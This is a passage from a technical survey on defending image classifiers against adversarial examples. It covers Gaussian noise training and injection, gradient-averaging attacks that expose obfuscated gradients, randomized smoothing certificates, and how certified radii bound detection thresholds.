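Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed noise augmentation as a defence. They trained on ten noisy copies of each image, with $\sigma = 0.3$ for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They reasoned that adversarial training protects the network in only a few directions around each image, while noise covers many. They combined the noise with bounded ReLU units, whose output is capped at 1, to stop small changes from growing as they pass through the layers.

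Early results suggested that noise augmentation made networks much harder to fool. Zantedeschi and colleagues used a one-step attack and increased the size of the change to each image until the label switched. Noise augmentation raised the average change needed, relative to the image, from 0.202 to 0.440. On MNIST, it also lowered the average gradient of the loss at test images from 0.061 to 0.024, as expected from Bishop's penalty. However, combining noise augmentation with bounded units gave an average gradient of 0.075, higher than in the undefended network.

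The same paper also reports weaker results. When the attack images came from another CIFAR-10 network, noise augmentation raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 52% to 60%. Against DeepFool, C&W and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, the noise-trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one.

Later that year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their standard attack on it unmodified. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average $L_2$ change for 1,000 test images from each collection, with the target class chosen at random.

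| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded units only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise augmentation increased the distance to the boundary by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, but the changes needed to cross it were still inconspicuous. Carlini and Wagner note that adversarial training increases the distance by much more. The difference between the 118% and 30% gains probably comes mostly from the attacks used. A one-step attack moves in a straight line along the gradient at the original image, and when that line misses the nearest part of the boundary, the attack needs a much larger change. Training that makes this gradient a poorer guide can therefore appear to increase the distance substantially.

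### Noise in the layers and in the weights

Some defences add noise inside the network, to the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) or to the weights. This has different effects from adding noise to the input, as a linear model with one output, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, shows. Under squared error, noise on the input adds exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the average loss, so training favours smaller weights, which make the output less sensitive to the input. Noise on the weights adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\|x\|^2$, which doesn't depend on the weights, so noise of a fixed strength there has no effect on what this model learns.

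Noise on the weights of a deep network has a less direct effect. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) expands the loss around the weights, so the derivatives describe how the output responds to changes in the weights. A network can be insensitive to these changes but still sensitive to changes in the image.

Adding noise to activations penalises the sensitivity of later layers. According to *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), the noise discourages functions that vary rapidly with the input, acts most strongly on the layers closest to the output, and leads to larger classification margins.

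Dziedzic and Krishnan compared adding noise at the input, inside the network, and in both places on CIFAR-10. Their RobustNet, a design from earlier work, adds noise before every convolutional layer, including the first, so it also adds noise to the input. Noise in both places worked better than noise in only one under C&W attacks designed for the defence.

Adding noise to the values passing between layers also worked better than adding it to the weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute this to the network tolerating more noise in those values before its predictions fail, since they vary about ten times as much as the weights do and there are about ten times as many of them.

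### Noise only at test time

Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding noise at test time gives almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network was also trained with noise. Training with noise can move the decision boundary, which noise added only at test time leaves in place.

Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to the weights of an ordinary network only at test time hardly reduced its accuracy but did not make it more robust. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the network was no better than random guessing. A network trained with the noise could still classify at $\sigma = 0.07$ and was more robust there, though less accurate on clean images.

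Training with noise did not make RobustNet secure. When PGD averaged its gradients over ten draws of noise, it cut the network's accuracy by about another 10%, so the noise had been hiding part of the network's weakness. Averaging the network's predictions over several runs helped against weak attacks but hurt against strong ones, because those already made most individual runs wrong.

RobustNet did better than adversarial training against C&W but worse against PGD, the attack used in adversarial training. Combining RobustNet with adversarial training generally worked better than either alone. These comparisons depend on how well the attacks handled the noise, and attacks on one popular defence had handled it poorly.

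### Robustness that comes from noisy gradients

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add Gaussian noise to each layer's weights in proportion to how much those weights vary, and let training set the proportion. The noise stays on at test time. With ordinary training, the proportions fell to between 0.001 and 0.009, almost removing the noise, and PGD reduced accuracy to zero. They therefore combined the method with adversarial training, which kept the noise substantial in some of the early layers.

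The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 8/255. All the networks had adversarial training, and their clean accuracy was between 83% and 86%.

| Place of the noise | Noise on at test time | Noise off at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.1% |
| Weights | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Input | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Activations (layer outputs) | 43.8% | 33.9% |

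All three versions seem more robust than adversarial training alone when the noise is on, but they are less robust than it when the noise is off. Training with noise therefore did not make this network's weights more robust on their own. Rakin and colleagues tried noise on the weights in seven network sizes, and only one was more robust than plain adversarial training after they switched the noise off.

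The two remaining explanations are that noise at test time protects the network, or that it only spoils the gradients that PGD follows. Rakin and colleagues argued for the first. Their defence showed none of the warning signs of spoiled gradients on a standard checklist, such as one-step attacks working better than many-step ones. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 did not break it either, though they expected extra steps to overcome a defence that relied only on noisy gradients.

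Taking more steps works less well than averaging gradients, though. Suppose the noise leaves a single gradient with the right direction for a pixel only 60% of the time. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, the pixel's value keeps moving back and forth, however many steps the attack takes. If the attack averages 25 gradients before each step, the direction is right about 90% of the time.

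Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran that attack on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, they used 100 classes and averaged 25 gradients. For DeiT-S, a transformer, they used all 1,000 classes and averaged five gradients. Every network was again adversarially trained.

| Network and attack limit | No noise, PGD | Noise on weights, PGD | Noise on weights, averaged PGD |
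|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

In every row, the noise appears to help against ordinary PGD but reduces robustness when the attack averages its gradients. Noise on activations had the same effect on the ResNet-50, whose accuracy at 2/255 was 66.7% under ordinary PGD and 59.0% under the averaged attack.

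The noise did raise clean accuracy, from 78.1% to 82.0% for the ResNet-50 at 4/255. One possible explanation for both effects is that the adversarial examples used in training also came from single noisy gradients, so they were weaker than intended, and training the network to resist them reduced clean accuracy less. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

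None of this applies to training with noise that is turned off at test time. Carlini and Wagner's gains of 30% and 18% are small, but they came from an attack with clean gradients. Ford and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a check that takes little compute and needs no attack. They tried it on several published ImageNet defences that only made gradients unusable, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in noise, whereas a defence that moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs usually should.

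### What this does to the noise test

None of the detection experiments described so far compares the same classifier with and without noise training, so the effect on the noise test has to be inferred. The best evidence is for the effect on clean images. Ford and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network was 75.9% accurate on clean images and 40.3% accurate on copies with the benchmark's Gaussian noise, averaged over the five strengths, so at least 35.6% of the noisy copies had changed label. For the network trained with noise up to 0.4, accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 67.5%, which implies that at least 6.7% changed label. Both figures are lower limits, but a gap that large should allow a defender to use stronger test noise with the same number of false alarms.

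Training with noise would let the test use stronger noise, which would catch adversarial examples further past the boundary. Suppose noise training moves a flat boundary 18% further from a clean CIFAR-10 image, from 0.27 to 0.32. If the defender accepts a 5% flip rate on that image, the test can use $\sigma = 0.19$ instead of 0.16. If the test flags an image when at least five of 20 noisy copies change label, the chance of catching an adversarial example 0.15 past the boundary rises from 29% to 46%.

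The attacker can undo this by going 0.18 past the boundary instead of 0.15. In the flat model, noise training increases every distance by the same factor, so an attack needs a larger change, but the result is no easier to detect. To match the clean image's stability, the attacker now needs a change of 0.64 instead of 0.54, which is still well within a limit of 8/255.

Real networks may differ from this in either direction. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise increased tolerance of noise more than it increased the distance to the nearest error. If only clean images gain the extra tolerance, the defender can raise $\sigma$ by more than 18%, which improves the test.

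Training with noise may also make the wrong class more stable under noise. A network trained this way has to give nearly the same output over a wide area around each image, so its gradient at an image should be closer to the average gradient over noisy copies of that image. An ordinary PGD attack on that network would then resemble a noise-averaged attack on an ordinary network, and would tend to produce noise-resistant examples even if the attacker didn't know about the noise test.

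Training with noise could weaken the log-odds test more than a count of label changes, if Roth and colleagues are right that the log-odds test works because attacks overfit to the exact image. Such training discourages the network from relying on exact combinations of pixel values. If adversarial examples for the new network no longer depend on those combinations, noise will shift their logits less, making them harder for the test to detect.

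Measuring the net effect would require training two copies of the same network, one with noise and one without. Each copy would need its own test $\sigma$, its own adversarial examples, and a threshold chosen so that both copies have the same false positive rate. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that examples made for an ordinary network did not transfer to RobustNet, so testing both copies on examples made for the one trained without noise would make noise training look far more helpful than it is.

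## What noise can guarantee

Testing a detector or a noise-trained network shows only how well it withstood the attacks that were tried, and a better attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label a classifier gives to a particular input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a proof from Gaussian noise, for changes measured in $L_2$ distance and for networks of any size.

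Randomized smoothing resembles Cao and Gong's region vote, with Gaussian noise in place of uniform noise. It starts from an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x+\eta)=c\right], \qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The theorem is that $g$ gives the same label to every input closer to $x$ than the certified radius

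$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the base classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "dog" and 1% "cat". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, $R$ is $0.25\times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have an adversarial example very close to $x$, so a defender who wants the guarantee has to return the label that wins the vote.

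### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the proof has to cover the worst possible one. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the defender knows only what share of the old cloud had each label. The top label loses the most votes if its region covers points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst region therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the input. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing.)

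The shift brings the input closer to that boundary by $\|\delta\|$, so the top label keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\right).$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. The two bounds are equal when $\|\delta\| = R$. In the example, "dog" keeps at least 91% of the vote after a shift of 0.5, but its share could fall to 50% after a shift of 1.16.

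With two classes, $R$ is the same expression as Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error, which assumes a flat boundary. For the vote, $R$ is a guaranteed minimum, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same two probabilities but a vote that changes. A particular network's vote may stay the same well beyond its certified radius. For example, they construct a classifier whose vote is the same everywhere although its certified radius is close to zero.

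### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, chosen so that it exceeds the true value in at most 0.1% of runs.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise, abstain.

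The last step treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to one runner-up. This is simple but can waste information. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.4$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the theorem gives a radius of 0.26, but the procedure abstains because $p_A$ is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that separate bounds for each class do better at large radii, while the single bound does better at small ones. It proposes a method that combines their strengths.

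The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the bound is $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives a radius of $0.55\sigma$ for 20 copies, $1.50\sigma$ for 100 and $3.81\sigma$ for 100,000. The noise test that accepts an image when up to four of 20 copies change label certifies nothing at this level of confidence, because 16 matching labels out of 20 give a bound of about 0.44.

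Certification took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), which tries to avoid most of these runs, estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Returning a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. At that setting, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images, most of which it would have labelled wrongly.

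### Preparing the network for noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the smoothed classifier is usually wrong if the base network was trained without noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noisy copies look very different from the training images. A network that labels everything noisy "frog" would have a large radius for "frog" on every image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the effect of noise augmentation for non-Gaussian noise and the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Without augmentation, three earlier methods gave the right label and a radius of at least 0.5 for 10–13% of CIFAR-10 images, about what guessing would achieve. With it, they did so for 56–70%. The versions trained without noise still reached 7–10% at a radius of 3.0, as one would expect from networks that give nearly every noisy image the same label.

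Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$. Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier in the theorem. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise. Here the model denoises in one step, rather than the many used to generate images, because more steps take longer and accumulate errors.

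A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so its output is the original image plus leftover error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured this error on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found it grew with $\sigma$. To address this, they train the classifier on denoised images, using a search like PGD to find noise that the denoiser handles badly.

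### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that get the right label with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results were:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | $r=0$ | $r=0.25$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.75$ | $r=1.0$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
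| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Stronger noise certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. At $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy is zero beyond a radius of about 0.95, because 100,000 noisy copies of an image are too few to certify a larger radius. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracies were 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0.

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in earlier attack experiments. A limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an $L_2$ change of 1.74, which is more than the largest radius in the table. On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, even 2/255 allows a change of about 3.0.

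Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But it also doubles the length (L2 norm) of a change that has a fixed size at every pixel, so the larger radius doesn't cover larger changes of this kind.

Certified accuracy has improved since 2019. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reported the best results at the time, at radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still used its method as the baseline. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a new best for $L_2$ certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

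The main alternative to smoothing uses networks with a known limit $K$ on how fast the output can change with distance. In the two-class case, a lead of $z$ then guarantees a radius of $z/K$. These certificates are certain rather than 99.9% reliable, and each takes a single run of the network, with no random samples. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a best certified accuracy of 78.1% for CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.141. Cohen and colleagues gave no result at that radius, but their network with $\sigma = 0.12$ had 83% accuracy at a radius of zero and 60% at 0.25.

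Such networks used to perform poorly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and reports gains of up to 8% on ImageNet at a radius of 1 over earlier networks of this type. Even so, a radius of 0.141 is only about a twelfth of the largest change that 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports much higher figures for its method, 76–81% on CIFAR-10 at an $L_1$ radius of 3.0. A limit on $L_1$ distance permits far fewer changes than the same limit on $L_2$ distance, so these figures can't be compared with the $L_2$ results. The method also replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation, so the figures depend on how accurate that approximation is.

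### Large certificates for wrong labels

A large certified radius around a received image shows that its label is stable, but the label may still be wrong and the image may still have been altered by an attacker. An attacker who can make a large change without people noticing can move an image so far into the wrong class that the wrong label also has a large certified radius.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with an attack that makes smooth areas of the image lighter or darker and largely preserves the colours. The changes have a large $L_2$ length but look natural. The attack is noise-averaged, using 400 noisy copies, and it found a wrong label for every image on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. The table gives the average certified radii.

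| Images | Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean images | Attacked images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average than clean ones. That is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. Their ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

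Certificates that do not use noise have the same problem. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks that calculate limits on their output for all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Among the larger networks, an average of 33% of attacked images received a certified wrong label, while only 29% of clean images received a certified correct label.

This is consistent with the theorem. If the smoothed classifier gives an image a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.65, it gives every image within 0.65 the same wrong label. If it labels the original correctly, the original must be more than 0.65 away.

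### What a stability threshold buys

That last observation leads to a guarantee for detection. Suppose a clean input $x$ has the right label and a radius of $R$, and a detector accepts only inputs with a radius of at least $T$. Let $x'$ be an accepted input with a wrong label. Every point closer than $R$ to $x$ has the right label, and every point closer than $T$ to $x'$ has the wrong one. If $x$ and $x'$ were less than $R+T$ apart, some point on the line between them would need both labels. Therefore

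$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ge R+T.$$

Without the threshold, the attacker would need a change of only $R$.

The threshold amounts to a noise test with a limit on the flip rate. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $T = 0.5$, the detector must establish that the top label's share is at least $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, so it tolerates a flip rate of up to 16%. The guarantee is consistent with the attacks that defeated earlier noise tests, because weak noise guarantees very little. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a maximum flip rate of 5%, $T$ is 0.16. A clean image that only just passes also has an $R$ of 0.16, so the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 0.33. Those attacks could use perturbations of up to 1.74.

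The cost is that the detector also rejects clean images with a radius below $T$. To protect an image against all changes shorter than 1.0, its own radius must be at least $T$, so that the detector accepts it, and at least $1-T$, so that $R+T$ reaches 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$ then give:

| Threshold $T$ | Clean images accepted with the right label | Of all clean images, share protected against changes shorter than 1.0 |
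|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 32% |

The best threshold $T$ for protection is half the attacker's limit. It raises the share of protected images from 22% to 43%, but it rejects about a third of the clean images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Covering every perturbation within 8/255 would require $T = 0.87$, and the detector would then accept and correctly label fewer than 32% of clean images.

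"Protected" here means that no wrong label gets through, but an attacker can still cause rejections. If a clean image has a radius of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, a change slightly larger than 0.1 may be enough to get the image rejected. Cohen and colleagues note a similar weakness in plain smoothing: an attacker can make the classifier abstain with a change slightly smaller than $R$.

Sampling error weakens the guarantee a little. In each test, the detector has up to a 0.1% chance of overestimating the radius of the received input. An attacker who can submit the same image 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, therefore has up to a 63% chance of getting it through. The chance is that high only for images whose true radius is just below the threshold. The defender can lower the permitted error to one in a million, which reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify only slightly,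 from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

### Detection at twice the distance

When $R$ and $T$ are both $\varepsilon/2$, the result matches the direction of Tramèr's equivalence that turns a secure classifier into a detector secure at twice the distance. A certificate replaces his ideal detector's search around each input, but the method then rejects some secure inputs because it cannot certify them.

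The other half of the result turns a detector into a classifier that is secure at half the distance. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier needs a search that takes far too much computation to run. Trying only two settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would take about $10^{925}$ runs of the detector.

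Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, which supports Tramèr's argument that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. That argument makes very strong detection results suspicious. For example, Miller and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2019 whose results imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against $L_2$ changes of up to 1.45, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 30%. Most of the detectors he examined had such results because their inventors had not tested adaptive attacks. A claim that a noise test is secure up to 8/255 deserves the same scrutiny as a claim that a classifier is secure up to 4/255.

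Certified results can be used to check the factor of two, because weak attacks cannot inflate them. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem means less here, because someone with unlimited computing power could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby point. Still, the close match suggests that, with current techniques, letting a defence reject inputs roughly doubles the distance it can cover.
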